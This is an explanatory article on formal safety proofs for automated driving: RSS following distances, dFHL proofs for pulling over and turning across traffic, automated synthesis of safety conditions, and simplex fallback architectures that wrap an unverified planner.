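A car that always kept the distance needed in the worst conditions would be impractical on a dry summer road. Koopman and colleagues therefore propose dividing the operational design domain into small parts called micro-ODDs, such as "flat and dry" or "steep and icy". Engineers prove the rule for the worst case in each part, and the car switches between parts as conditions change. The proof is exact within each part, so the remaining uncertainty is whether the car has chosen the right part. This problem is more manageable because the car can use temperature, maps and weather reports to choose, but a car that fails to recognise black ice will still keep the wrong distance.

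*VLM-CASE* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a vision-language model, a neural network that processes images and text, to make this kind of choice. Every two seconds the model labels the road surface, weather, time of day and artificial light in the front camera's image. A fixed mapping converts the labels into values for friction and visibility, which set the limits for a conventional controller that acts 20 times per second. On a snowy road the limits allow less braking and steering, and in fog they require a larger gap. In simulation the system completed every trial and did better than a controller without this adaptation. It can slow the car before the tyres reach the snow, whereas most friction estimates need the tyres to be on the surface already. However, the guarantee now depends on the learned model's labels, and the only labels for the surface are dry, wet and snow, with none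 for ice.

The response time can vary too. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (Dehler, Thakur and Buchholz, 2026) covers a car that sends its planning task to a remote server to save energy and computing power. The wireless connection makes the response slower. Suppose the response time is 0.6 seconds with the car's own planner and 1 second with the server, and switching back takes 0.05 seconds. At 100 km/h, the car then needs a gap of 72 metres to use the server safely, and 51 metres to switch back and brake in time. Between these distances, the car keeps using the server but prepares its own planner to take over, a state Dehler and colleagues call "guarded". Below 51 metres, it switches back and brakes. They tested the method in simulation and on a real car.

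### Caution and traffic flow

Even with correct parameters, a safe gap may be too long for busy roads. If cars are 4.5 metres long and travel at 100 km/h, one lane can carry about 1,900 cars per hour with gaps of 48 metres, but only about 760 with gaps of 127 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues recognised this conflict between safety and traffic flow and wanted regulators to set the parameters, because the values determine what every driver may assume about the others. This would make the choice public but would not remove the conflict.

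Researchers have also tried to shorten the gap. Hasuo mentions an extension by De Iaco, Smith and Czarnecki (2020) that allows the car to swerve as well as brake, so it needs less room ahead. *SafeCast* (2025), a system that predicts the movements of other vehicles, infers limits on acceleration and braking from their recorded movements. This makes its predictions less cautious, but the hardest recorded braking may be much gentler than emergency braking, so these limits are a weak basis for a proof.

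The right amount of caution depends on the purpose. *ScenePilot* (2026), a method for generating difficult test scenarios, replaces the RSS distances with shorter ones based on the vehicles' physical limits. The longer distances are desirable on the road, but in testing they would exclude situations that a good planner could still handle safely.

### Road users who break the rules

Some human drivers will break the RSS rules. If a car cuts in 20 metres ahead at 100 km/h, the RSS condition becomes false and the lemma no longer applies. The subject vehicle should brake until the gap is safe again, but if the new car makes an emergency stop before then, the two may collide. Mobileye has two rules that reduce this danger but do not remove it. An automated car must give up its right of way when somebody else ignores it, and it may leave its lane to avoid a crash if doing so does not cause another.

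In Xconomy's *Mobileye Sets Safety-Based Rules of the Road for Self-Driving Tech* (2018), Amnon Shashua argued that the other driver is to blame for a crash if the manufacturer can show that its car made no sensing mistake. That condition is hard to meet, because perception systems do make mistakes. His conclusion also holds only where courts accept the RSS interpretation of reasonable care, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that the legal meaning of care changes over time.

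### Ambiguities in the five rules

In *Algorithmic Ethics*, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021) translated several of the rules into deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. They found the fourth and fifth rules, on limited visibility and avoiding crashes, too vague to translate.

The right-of-way rule is ambiguous. One natural reading is that a car must ensure that either it does not proceed or everybody else has given way. But if the car skids on a wet road and cannot avoid entering a junction, the logic then requires it to ensure that everybody else gives way, which it has no power to do. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas instead chose a version in which a car does not proceed unless it has received the right of way. They also gave the cars as a group a duty to let somebody go first, since otherwise all of them could wait forever.

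Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's most serious objection concerns accidents between other vehicles. In RSS, a car checks its distance to each neighbour separately and obeys the strictest of the resulting limits. It has no responsibility for what happens between two of its neighbours. For example, a driver who brakes repeatedly for no reason may make the car behind brake too, so that a third car runs into the second. RSS permits a car to deliberately not refrain from helping to cause such an accident. In Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's logic, this is equivalent to helping to cause it, so RSS permits that too.

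This objection has a partial answer within RSS, because the third car in this example can hit the second only if it was following too closely or reacted too slowly. If all three cars kept their distance, the repeated braking would be annoying but harmless. The objection therefore matters most in mixed traffic, where an automated car can follow every RSS rule and still provoke a crash among drivers who don't. Keeping the checks separate also makes the proof manageable. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues show that if a car also had to speed up for somebody approaching fast from behind, it could be required to brake and speed up at the same time whenever the car ahead braked.

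## Pulling over and turning across traffic: proofs for whole manoeuvres

The rule for following another car has only one response, braking. But many situations call for several actions in the right order, or depend on how two cars react to each other. *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* (Haydon, Bondu and colleagues, 2023) mentions a simulated car that drove dangerously at an intersection even though a software library of RSS rules was protecting it. The library had no rule for intersections and applied essentially the car-following rule.

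Hasuo's group used the project's proof system, differential Floyd-Hoare logic (dFHL), to derive rules for pulling over to the shoulder across a lane of traffic and for braking during a turn across oncoming traffic.

### Programs that contain motion

In dFHL, a driving manoeuvre is a hybrid program, which mixes ordinary program commands with differential equations. The ordinary commands set a variable, run two steps in order, choose between two branches or repeat a step. The additional command is the differential while-loop, written dwhile. This loop describes a car that brakes until it stops:

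```
dwhile (v > 0) { ẋ = v, v̇ = −b }
```

Here x is the car's position, v its speed and b its braking rate, and a dot means "rate of change". The position changes at rate v and the speed falls at rate b while v is above zero. The loop ends at the first moment when the condition in round brackets is false. Such a moment must exist, so dFHL allows v > 0 but not v ≥ 0. The condition v ≥ 0 still holds when the speed is exactly zero and fails at every later moment, so there is no first moment when it is false.

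Statements about hybrid programs take the form of a Hoare quadruple:

{A} α {B} : S

It means that if A holds when program α starts, then α finishes, B holds at the end, and S holds at every moment from start to finish. The ordinary Hoare triple has no S and doesn't guarantee that the program finishes.

An RSS rule fits this form directly. A is the RSS condition, α is the proper response, and S is the requirement that the car does not collide with anything. B can state a goal, such as standing still at a particular place, and has no counterpart in the original RSS. National Institute of Informatics' *A New Method for Mathematically Proving the Safety of Automated Driving Vehicles* (2022) presents goal-aware RSS, an extension that adds such goals. Hasuo's team developed it with Mazda.

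### Proving where a braking car stops

A car travelling at 20 m/s and braking at 5 m/s² takes four seconds to stop. The table shows its motion second by second, and the fourth column gives the distance v²/(2b) that it still needs to stop from its current speed.

| Time (s) | Speed v (m/s) | Position x (m) | v²/(2b) (m) | Sum of the last two (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| 1 | 15 | 17.5 | 22.5 | 40 |
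| 2 | 10 | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| 3 | 5 | 37.5 | 2.5 | 40 |
| 4 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 40 |

The sum never changes, and the proof rests on this fact. The position grows at rate v. By the chain rule, v²/(2b) changes at the rate (2v/2b) × (−b), which is −v. The two rates cancel, so x + v²/(2b) stays constant at every moment, including those between the rows. When the car stops, v is zero and the whole sum is the position. A car that starts at position 0 with speed v therefore stops at v²/(2b), which is 40 metres here. The corresponding quadruple is

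{x = 0 and v = 20}  brake at 5 until v = 0  {x = 40 and v = 0} : x ≤ 40

The S part holds because v²/(2b) is never negative, so x can never exceed the sum.

Eberhart, Dubut and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Verification of Automated Driving*, explain the general rule for such loops. The person writing the proof has to supply three expressions:

- The invariant is a property that the motion preserves, here that x + v²/(2b) equals 40.
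- The variant is a quantity that falls until the loop ends, here the speed v.
- The terminator is a negative number or expression that limits how slowly the variant may fall, here −b.

The terminator is necessary because a quantity can fall forever without reaching zero. If a speed halved every second, for example, the loop would never end. The terminator is not allowed to rise over time, so the variant keeps falling at least as fast as it must at the start.

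The same rule gives a formal proof for following another car. The program has two loops, one in which the subject vehicle accelerates during its response time and one in which it brakes. The invariant of the first loop is that the gap is at least the RSS distance for the remaining response time. As the response time runs out, the required distance shrinks at least as fast as the gap. In the second loop the remaining response time is zero. The acceleration of the car ahead is an "environment variable", which can change at any moment within fixed limits. The invariant cannot contain such variables, so the proof holds however the other driver brakes within those limits.

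### Joining one step to the next

Braking at once is the wrong response if the car has to stop at a point 100 metres ahead. At 20 m/s it would stop 60 metres short. It should first cruise for three seconds, which takes it to 40 metres from the target, and then brake. In dFHL this is a program with two steps, α and β:

- {at least 40 m to the target}  α: cruise  {exactly 40 m to the target}
- {exactly 40 m to the target}  β: brake  {standing at the target}

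Both statements assume a speed of 20 m/s when the step begins. As in ordinary Floyd-Hoare logic, the two proofs fit together because the postcondition of α is the precondition of β:

from {A} α {B} : S and {B} β {C} : S follows {A} α; β {C} : S

The semicolon means "and then". If S holds throughout each step, it holds throughout the whole manoeuvre. One can later replace either step without redoing the proof of the other, provided the condition B between them stays the same.

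### Why avoiding collisions is not enough

The pull-over scenario takes place on a straight road with three lanes, the third of which is the shoulder. The subject vehicle drives behind car 3 in Lane 1, while car 2 drives ahead of car 1 in Lane 2. The subject vehicle has to cross Lane 2 and stop at a fixed point on the shoulder. A car that drives itself while its occupant looks away from the road needs this manoeuvre, for example when it is about to leave the conditions it was designed for.

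The original RSS rules can keep the subject vehicle safe here without getting it to the shoulder. If the vehicle only keeps a safe distance from the car ahead, it can stay in Lane 1 beside car 1 until it has passed the stopping point. Hasuo's 2023 slides, *Proving Safety of Automated Driving Vehicles*, show a simulation in which a car using the original rules avoided all collisions but never reached the shoulder.

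To get across, the subject vehicle has to decide early whether to pass car 1 or let it go ahead. Both choices can look safe at first. To pass, the subject vehicle must accelerate, and the faster it goes, the more road it needs to stop. A rule based only on the next few seconds cannot determine whether enough road will be left at the end.

### Deriving the pull-over rule from its last step

Hasuo's team first divides the scenario into stages with simpler goals. The table shows the stages for merging in front of car 1, as restated in *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (Kobayashi, Bondu and Ishikawa, 2024).

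| Stage | Goal | Keep the RSS distance from | Proper response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Match the speed of car 2, with safe gaps to cars 1 and 2 | car 3 | accelerate, cruise and brake as the situation requires |
| 2 | Move to Lane 2 | cars 2 and 3 | cruise, then brake |
| 3 | Move to the shoulder | car 2 | cruise, then brake |
| 4 | Stop at the target | none | cruise, then brake |

Merging behind car 1 has four similar stages, but in the first the subject vehicle drops back from car 1 and slows to the minimum legal speed.

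The team next finds a precondition for each stage, starting from the last. Stage 4 works if the distance to the target is at least v²/(2b), by the braking proof above. Stage 3 must therefore bring the car to the shoulder and leave at least v²/(2b) to the target. Its precondition is that the subject vehicle is in Lane 2, is no faster than car 2, keeps the RSS distance from car 2 and still has v²/(2b) of road left. This precondition becomes part of what stage 2 must achieve, and the team continues in this way back to the first stage.

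A simplified example shows what this procedure gains. Suppose the subject vehicle and car 1 drive side by side at 20 m/s, and the vehicles ahead are too far away to matter. The subject vehicle accelerates at 2 m/s² and brakes at 5 m/s², and each lane change takes three seconds. It may merge once it is 15 metres ahead of car 1 at the same speed, or 15 metres behind car 1 at a speed of at least 15 m/s. The table adds up the length of road the subject vehicle needs, from the last stage to the first.

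| Stage | Merge in front of car 1 | Merge behind car 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 4. Stop on the shoulder | 40 m | 22.5 m |
| 3. Move to the shoulder | 60 m | 45 m |
| 2. Move to Lane 2 | 60 m | 45 m |
| 1. Get ready to merge | 107 m | 55 m |
| Total | 267 m | 167.5 m |

With 300 metres left, both plans work. With 200 metres left, the car has to merge behind car 1, and a controller that accelerates because the road ahead looks clear will overshoot the target. With 150 metres left, neither plan works, so the car should have started the manoeuvre earlier.

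In the last step, the team joins the alternative plans into one rule. Its RSS condition is that the precondition of at least one plan holds. Its proper response is to go through the plans in order and carry out the first one whose precondition holds. The actual rule has more cases than this example, because there are several ways to combine acceleration, cruising and braking in the first stage.

People still have to choose the stages and responses, while software supports the derivation and checks each logical step. According to JST's *Mathematical Proof of Safety for Self-Driving Cars* (2022), a rule for a complex scenario takes a few weeks, and Hasuo estimates about one person-month. At this rate, a hundred scenarios would take one person more than eight years. Countries with different traffic laws and customs may also need different rules. However, carmakers can share the finished rules,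 and checking a proof is much easier than finding it.

### The price of a guaranteed goal

The rule for following a car assumes that the car ahead may brake as hard as it can at any moment. The pull-over rule makes the much stronger assumption that all three other vehicles stay in their lanes and drive at constant speeds within the legal limits. The one exception Eberhart and colleagues describe is that a vehicle that gets closer than the RSS distance to the one ahead brakes until the distance is safe again.

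The rule needs some assumption of this kind to guarantee arrival. If car 1 could change its speed freely, it could stay beside the subject vehicle all the way to the stopping point, and the subject vehicle would have no way to get across. Collision avoidance needs less cooperation, because a car can usually give up its plan and brake.

However, constant speed is unrealistic over the ten or more seconds the manoeuvre takes, especially when a car with its indicator on is trying to merge. Once another vehicle brakes, the theorem no longer guarantees that the subject vehicle will reach the shoulder. The subject vehicle can still brake safely behind the vehicle ahead, because the S part of the quadruple requires the RSS distance throughout, which is stricter than only requiring that no collision occurs. The team later proved a controller that falls back on this response.

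The model also simplifies how the subject vehicle moves. The vehicle occupies both lanes during a lane change and only the new one afterwards. The logic does not describe steering or sideways motion. In Kobayashi and colleagues' version, the precondition of stage 3 has no separate term for the distance covered during the lane change, and the RSS distance leaves out the response time.

A real controller makes decisions at intervals, which is one source of delay. Kobayashi and colleagues took this into account when they studied how long a complex planner may stay in control before the proved response has to take over. In the last stage, the planner must hand over earlier than the braking distance, v²/(2b), would suggest. That distance is 40 metres at 20 m/s, but the car may be accelerating, and the switch takes effect only in the next cycle. Their condition therefore covers the next two cycles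 and assumes full acceleration throughout. With one-second cycles and an acceleration of 2 m/s², the car could travel 44 metres in those two cycles and reach 24 m/s, from which it needs another 57.6 metres to stop, so the planner must hand over about 102 metres before the target. Shorter cycles bring this figure closer to 40 metres.

### Turning across oncoming traffic

At an intersection, the difficulty is that two cars affect each other. In the case Haydon and colleagues studied, traffic drives on the left and the subject vehicle is turning right on a green light. An oncoming vehicle is going straight, also on green. Their paths cross in an area called the collision zone, and the cars count as colliding if both are in it at once.

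The proper response here is to brake as hard as possible. This is not always safe, because the subject vehicle may stop in the middle of the zone. Haydon and colleagues wanted to compute the RSS condition for this response, meaning all the positions and speeds from which braking this way does not lead to a collision.

The result depends on which car arrives first and how each driver reacts. In this example, both cars have a response time of 0.3 seconds and brake at 5 m/s². The subject vehicle drives at 12 m/s, so it needs 18 metres to respond and stop. If the zone begins 20 metres ahead, it stops outside and the cars cannot collide there. If the zone begins 12 metres ahead, it enters after about 1.15 seconds and stops six metres inside. The other driver then has to react. If the other vehicle approaches at 15 m/s and accelerates at 2 m/s² until it starts to brake, it needs about 56 metres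 to stop before the zone. A smaller distance can still be safe if the other vehicle has left the zone by the time the subject vehicle arrives.

It is easy to make mistakes when listing such cases by hand, so Haydon and colleagues describe each car separately and have a computer combine the descriptions. They use a new kind of diagram, the hybrid control flow graph. Each node, called a location, contains differential equations that describe motion, and each arrow has a condition called a guard. The system leaves a location as soon as the guard on one of its outgoing arrows becomes true.

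The model of the intersection consists of six small graphs, three for each car:

- One graph records whether the car is before, in or past the collision zone.
- Another describes its speed, including when it starts to brake and when it stops.
- The third is a timer for its response time. The subject vehicle's timer runs from the beginning, and the other vehicle's timer starts when the subject vehicle enters the zone.

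A graph can read variables that belong to another graph but cannot change them. For example, the other driver can see where the subject vehicle is but cannot control it. Shared events synchronise the graphs. When the subject vehicle enters the zone, its position graph and the other vehicle's timer change location at the same time.

The other driver's behaviour before reacting is unknown, so the model tracks two extreme versions of the other vehicle, the fastest and the slowest. It counts the vehicle as being in the zone from when the fastest version arrives until the slowest leaves. Every possible behaviour lies between the two, so the proof covers them all, though this adds some unnecessary caution.

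### Computing the condition backwards

The computer joins the six graphs into a large one. A location of the large graph combines one location from each small graph, such as "subject vehicle braking in the zone, other vehicle before the zone, its timer running". The algorithm then gives each location a condition under which the rest of the manoeuvre is safe:

1. Every location with both cars in the zone gets the condition "false", since nothing can make it safe.
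2. Every other end location gets "true". The manoeuvre ends when one car has left the zone or both have stopped.
3. The algorithm goes back one location at a time. For each arrow out of a location, it computes when the system will take that arrow first and arrive with the next location's condition satisfied. It joins the results for all arrows with "or".
4. The condition for the starting location is the RSS condition.

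Two existing programs handle most of the mathematics. Mathematica solves the differential equations, which is possible because constant braking and acceleration give simple quadratic formulas. Z3, a program that checks whether logical formulas are always true, tests the conditions. The derivation took a couple of minutes, mostly in Z3. The graph must have no cycles, because otherwise the backward calculation might never reach the start.

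Haydon and colleagues supplied some of the facts for the procedure by hand, for instance that a car in the zone has a speed of at least zero and has passed the zone's edge. They expected that the computer could find such simple facts automatically, but left this to future work.

### Testing the intersection rule

A proved condition can still be useless if it forbids too much. For example, a condition that is never true would be safe but would forbid every manoeuvre. Haydon and colleagues therefore compared their condition with simulations. They placed each car 5 to 45 metres from the centre of the zone, in steps of 5 metres, and gave it a speed of 3 to 18 m/s, in steps of 3 m/s, which produced 2,916 starting situations. They simulated each situation with eight accelerations of the other vehicle, from hard braking at 5 m/s² to speeding up at 2 m/s², for a total of 23,328 simulations.

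| | Judged safe by the RSS condition | Judged unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| No collision in any of the eight simulations | 2,296 | 62 |
| At least one collision | 0 | 558 |

None of the situations that the rule classified as safe led to a collision, so its warnings have a recall of 100 percent. Of the 620 situations that it classified as unsafe, 558 led to a collision, which gives a precision of 90 percent.

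The perfect recall follows from the theorem, so it mainly confirms that the software contains no obvious error. Cars in the simulator brake and accelerate at fixed rates, as they do in the model, so the test provides little information about real tyres and drivers. The precision is more informative, and it may understate the quality of the rule. The other vehicle kept the same acceleration in each simulation until it had to brake, but some of the 62 apparent false alarms could lead to a collision if its driver first sped up and then slowed down.

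The results also show an advantage over testing. In some of the 558 unsafe situations, only a few of the eight simulations ended in a collision, so a tester who tried one or two behaviours of the other driver could easily have missed the danger.

The guarantee assumes that only two cars matter, that both stay in their lanes, and that traffic on the crossing road stops at its red light. The model leaves out pedestrians and cyclists, who often cross the road into which a car is turning. The guarantee also assumes that the other driver brakes within the response time after the subject vehicle enters the zone. If that driver is looking at a phone and brakes later, the cars can crash even in a situation that counts as safe under the rule.

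The rule also covers only one response, braking. A car that cannot brake safely may still be able to accelerate and clear the zone. Haydon and colleagues propose a catalogue that lists a separate condition for each response, and the car would choose a response whose condition holds. They derived only the condition for braking.

### Finer models of motion and control

dFHL is most similar to differential dynamic logic (dL), an older proof system by André Platzer that also combines programs with differential equations. The theorem prover KeYmaera X is based on dL. Hasuo regards the two systems as similar in theory and describes dFHL as a simplified version that makes proofs easier for engineers to write.

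They differ mainly in how they are used. The programs in the pull-over and intersection proofs describe one particular response. A program in dL often leaves choices open, such as "any acceleration between these limits", and repeats its control decision any number of times. One proof then covers every controller that stays within the limits. Researchers call such a description a control envelope.

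*Slow Down, Move Over* uses this more detailed approach to prove that the RSS distance for following a car is the shortest safe one, since with any smaller gap some permitted behaviour of the two cars leads to a crash. It also proves a rule for two cars approaching each other head-on in the same lane, where both must stop. If each drives at 50 km/h, responds within 0.6 seconds, accelerates at up to 5 m/s² and brakes at 6 m/s², they need a gap of about 66 metres. A monitor derived from the model can check each step of a simulated drive and raise an alarm if the model does not allow it.

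That study left sideways motion as an open problem. A car has to stop before it can reverse, but it can drift left and then right without stopping, so the proofs for motion along the lane do not apply to sideways motion. The pull-over rule avoids this problem by recording only which lanes the car occupies. A more detailed model would also make the mathematics harder. If it included tyre friction, for example, the differential equations would no longer have simple solutions.

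Haydon and colleagues suggest that more detailed methods seem to trade flexibility for precision, and that a new variation of an intersection is easier to model in dFHL. This is plausible, given how few scenarios anyone has proved in full detail. However, nobody has tested it by applying both approaches to the same manoeuvre, and they leave a fuller comparison to future work.

### Automating the search for conditions

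Other researchers have automated the step that takes people the most thought, finding the condition that makes a response safe. *CESAR* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2023) starts from a sketch in dL that lists the possible actions and leaves their conditions blank. In one example, a train must stop before a point e on the track. It can accelerate at rate A or brake at rate B, and its controller chooses between them at least once every T seconds.

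The method treats the problem as a game. One player chooses the control actions and the other tries to make the train pass e. The states from which the first player can always win are the safe ones, but the game can go on forever, so the software cannot calculate them directly. It solves a simpler game in which the first player may only brake. This gives the condition

e − p > v²/(2B)

where p is the train's position. It is the precondition of the last pull-over stage again, apart from the strict inequality. Acceleration is permissible if the train will still satisfy this condition one control cycle later:

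e − p > vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2B)

The right-hand side has the same form as the first three terms of the RSS distance, with the control cycle in place of the response time. In this example braking is always the best way to stay safe, so the simpler game gives the exact answer. For systems that have to switch between actions, the software allows a limited number of switches, so it may miss some safe states but never classifies an unsafe state as safe.

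CESAR keeps a system safe indefinitely, whereas the pull-over rule also guarantees that the car reaches its goal. *From Zonotopes to Proof Certificates* (2025) has the same aim as CESAR but uses a different method. It computes a set of states within which the controller can always keep the system, then uses KeYmaera X to turn the result into a formal proof.

For lane changes, *On verification and constraint generation for families of similar hybrid automata* (2025) describes software that derives a condition for every car on a road at once, without a separate calculation for each possible number of cars. In one example, the software took 0.12 seconds to derive the condition under which a lane change preserves a minimum gap, which is that the distance required before the change must be at least as large as that gap. This condition is easy to guess, but the example shows that a computer can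 derive such a general constraint.

Control envelopes can also be used to prove facts about neural networks. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) uses a car-following example in which a dL proof shows that a controller within the envelope never causes a collision. The network must then be shown to stay within the envelope, which requires reasoning about its inputs and outputs but not about an unlimited period of driving. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) divides the proof in the same way for a simple model in which the controller sets the car's speed at least once every T seconds.

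The most recent work also looks at how to express rules for more varied roads. *MakSafe* (2026) divides the road into zones according to their role in traffic, forecasts a branching tree of possible movements, and checks whether planned actions comply with safety rules. It does this without dividing time into equal steps, so a brief violation cannot go undetected between two steps.

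## A proved fallback around Mazda's prototype planner

The proved rules for following a car, pulling over and turning each cover one manoeuvre, so they are not enough for an ordinary trip. Mazda's prototype planner is more flexible because it compares many possible paths at every time step, but nobody has proved it safe. In 2023, Eberhart and colleagues combined the two, so that the planner drives in normal traffic and a proved rule takes over when danger is near. Other researchers had already recommended using RSS this way, but theirs was the first formal proof that such a combination is safe.

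### The simplex architecture

*A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) explains that engineers first developed the simplex architecture, the design behind this work, to upgrade control and radar systems safely while they were running. It illustrates the need with a factory where researchers had found a better way to run a process, but the line manager refused to install it because the last software change had stopped production and cost thousands of dollars.

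Engineers often protect against computer failures by running the same program on several computers and following the majority, but this does not help with upgrades. If they upgrade a minority of the computers, the rest outvote the upgraded ones, and if they upgrade a majority, one bug in the new version brings down the system. Sha and colleagues instead kept a trusted controller beside the new one, ready to take over if the new one drove the machine out of its safe range. In a demonstration, a personal computer balanced an upright pendulum while audience members changed its control program. They could insert any bug without making the control worse than before. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) applied the design to a machine that makes semiconductors.

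In a car, the architecture has three parts:

- The advanced controller drives most of the time and aims at comfort and performance as well as safety.
- The baseline controller is simpler and aims only at safety.
- The decision module monitors the traffic and determines which controller drives.

An RSS rule's proper response serves as the baseline controller, and its condition serves as the decision module. With the parameters used earlier, the RSS distance for two cars at 100 km/h is 48.3 metres. If the decision module adds a margin of two metres, the planner is unrestricted while the gap is above 50.3 metres. When the gap shrinks to 50.3 metres, the baseline controller brakes.

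### Why the planner can remain a black box

A safety proof for the whole car has to cover the time when the planner drives, the time when the baseline controller drives, and the moment of the switch. Engineers must therefore prove three statements:

1. No collision is possible while the decision module's condition holds.
2. When that condition fails, the RSS condition still holds.
3. The proper response is safe whenever it starts with the RSS condition true.

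In the example, the first statement is true because cars more than 50.3 metres apart are not touching. The second is true because the gap and the speeds change continuously, so the gap cannot fall from 51 metres to 40 without passing through 50.3, where the baseline controller still has two metres to spare. The third follows from the existing proof of the RSS rule. None of these statements mentions how the planner chooses a path.

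The argument from continuity does not work for quantities that can jump, such as the lane in the pull-over model. The model records the subject vehicle's position as 1 in Lane 1, 1.5 while it occupies Lanes 1 and 2, and 2 in Lane 2. When the planner starts a lane change, the position jumps from 1 to 1.5, and the vehicles in Lane 2 suddenly matter. The decision module therefore checks its condition for the current position and for the positions half a lane to either side. The proof also assumes that the planner never skips a position, which engineers can enforce without knowing how the planner works.

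The proof still depends on a correct model of how the car brakes, and the decision module depends on correct measurements. The proof also assumes that the switch is immediate, but a real decision module checks the traffic at intervals, so it needs the extra margin that Kobayashi and colleagues calculated.

### Separating assumptions from guarantees

The Hoare quadruple {A} α {B} : S, which the project used for the pull-over rule, has a single place for everything that must hold throughout a manoeuvre. The S part can therefore mix what other drivers do with what the subject vehicle ensures. To prove what happens when other drivers stop cooperating, one has to separate these. Eberhart and colleagues use a Hoare quintuple:

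A : [P] α [Q] : G

The letters have new meanings here: P is the precondition, Q the postcondition, A an assumption about the surroundings, and G a guarantee. The quintuple means that if P holds when program α starts, and A holds throughout, then α finishes, Q holds at the end, and G holds at every moment. If A fails partway through, for example because another driver breaks the assumption after eight seconds, G still holds for the time before the failure.

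Their extended logic also has a way to interrupt a program. The program α ↓ C, read "α as long as C", runs α and stops it at the first moment when the condition C is false. It does this by adding C to the condition of every loop inside α. For a car that brakes until it stops,

```
dwhile (v > 0) { ẋ = v, v̇ = −b }  ↓  C
```

becomes

```
dwhile (v > 0 and C) { ẋ = v, v̇ = −b }
```

An ordinary loop that repeats α while C is true would check C only after each complete run of α, which could be too late to prevent a crash.

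With this construct, one can define a fallback from α to a second program β:

α →C β  means  (α ↓ C); if (not C) {β}

The car carries out α as long as C holds. If C fails, it carries out β.

### The strong and weak fallback rules

Eberhart and colleagues illustrate the fallback with one-way traffic, where the subject vehicle follows another car in a single lane and should stop at or beyond a target. The main program, α, slows to a minimum speed v_min, cruises to the target and then brakes to a stop. The fallback, β, brakes to a stop immediately. The switching condition C is that the car ahead drives faster than v_min.

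Suppose v_min is 10 m/s, and the subject vehicle starts at 20 m/s, brakes at 5 m/s² and has its target 200 metres ahead. It slows to 10 m/s over 30 metres, cruises for 170 metres and stops 10 metres later, at 210 metres. If the car ahead slows to 10 m/s after eight seconds, when the subject vehicle has travelled 90 metres, the subject vehicle switches to β and stops at 100 metres, well short of the target.

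The strong fallback rule covers the case in which nothing interrupts α:

from A : [P] α [Q] : (G and C) follows A : [P] α →C β [Q] : G

If α guarantees under assumption A that C never fails, then β never starts, and the combined program keeps all of α's guarantees. The rule's only side condition is that A and Q together imply G. In the example, A includes the assumption that the car ahead stays above v_min, so C always holds.

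The weak fallback rule covers the case in which C may fail. It starts from separate proofs of the two programs:

from A : [P] α [Q] : G and A′ : [P′] β [Q′] : G′ follows A′ : [P] α →C β [Q′] : G′

A′ is a weaker assumption than A. The rule requires that:

- A′ and C together imply A, so the guarantees of α apply until the interruption.
- A property E holds up to and including the moment of interruption, and E implies both P′ and G′. This ensures that β starts in a state that it can handle.
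- Q implies Q′, so a run that α completes without interruption also achieves the weaker goal.
- Q′ implies G′.

The property E is needed because α's guarantee may fail at the same instant as C. If the gap stays above 50 metres until some moment and then no longer does, it is exactly 50 metres at that moment, so the slightly weaker statement "the gap is at least 50 metres" is still true. Eberhart and colleagues call such a statement an interruption-extension.

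In one-way traffic, P′, G′ and E are all the statement that the gap exceeds the RSS distance. The program α maintains this gap, so β can start safely whenever the car ahead becomes too slow. The two rules then give these results:

| | Strong rule | Weak rule |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption about the car ahead | stays above v_min | changes speed within fixed limits and never reverses |
| Guarantee throughout | no collision | no collision |
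| Guarantee at the end | standing at or beyond the target | standing, possibly short of the target |

Both results apply to the same program. The subject vehicle does not have to predict which assumption will turn out to be true.

### Preventing endless switching

Once a fallback takes over, it never returns control. If the car ahead slows down for one second and then speeds up, the subject vehicle still brakes to a stop. The simplex architecture lets the planner resume once the danger has passed, but the planner and the baseline controller might then alternate forever. The planner could close the gap until the baseline controller brakes, regain control when the gap has grown, and close it again.

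Using different margins for the two switches prevents very rapid changes. With margins of two and five metres, for instance, the baseline controller takes over at 50.3 metres and gives up control only above 53.3. The controllers can still alternate slowly without end, though, and a complete proof must show that the manoeuvre finishes. Eberhart and colleagues propose two remedies:

- A counter records how often the baseline controller has taken over. Once the count exceeds a limit N, control no longer returns to the planner. If N is 3, the fourth takeover is final.
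- A timer makes the baseline controller drive for a minimum time after each takeover and rules out any return to the planner after a total time T. With a minimum of half a second and a T of 30 seconds, the planner can regain control at most 60 times.

Either remedy guarantees that the switching ends, provided each controller's program finishes. But the car may then remain under the cautious controller after the road has cleared. Without either remedy, engineers can still prove partial correctness, which covers everything in the quintuple except that the program finishes.

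### A fallback with two layers

Eberhart and colleagues combined the pull-over rule with the plain RSS distance rule, which needs weaker assumptions, in a layered simplex architecture:

| Controller | Assumption about other vehicles | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Mazda's planner | none | none |
| Goal-aware pull-over rule | constant speeds within the legal limits | safe distances and arrival at the stopping point |
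| Distance rule | speeds within the legal limits, and safe distances kept by vehicles behind | no collision |

One decision module monitors the planner and hands control to the pull-over rule before that rule's condition fails. A second monitors the pull-over rule, checking that the subject vehicle has enough distance ahead, that it will still have enough after any lane change it is about to start, and that none of the other three vehicles is accelerating or braking. If any check fails, the distance rule takes over. The pull-over rule can resume when the other vehicles are driving at constant speeds again, the margins are large enough, and at least one of its plans is still feasible.

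This lets the car degrade gracefully, losing one guarantee at a time. When another driver brakes, the car may miss the shoulder but remains safe. Oboril and Scholl added a further safety layer to RSS in 2021, but they supported it with empirical evidence rather than formal verification.

The theorem about the complete layered system establishes only partial correctness. It shows that if the other vehicles keep constant speeds and the manoeuvre ends, the car is at its stopping point, but it does not show that the manoeuvre ends. For the simpler design without a planner, in which the distance rule takes over permanently, the proof also shows that the manoeuvre ends.

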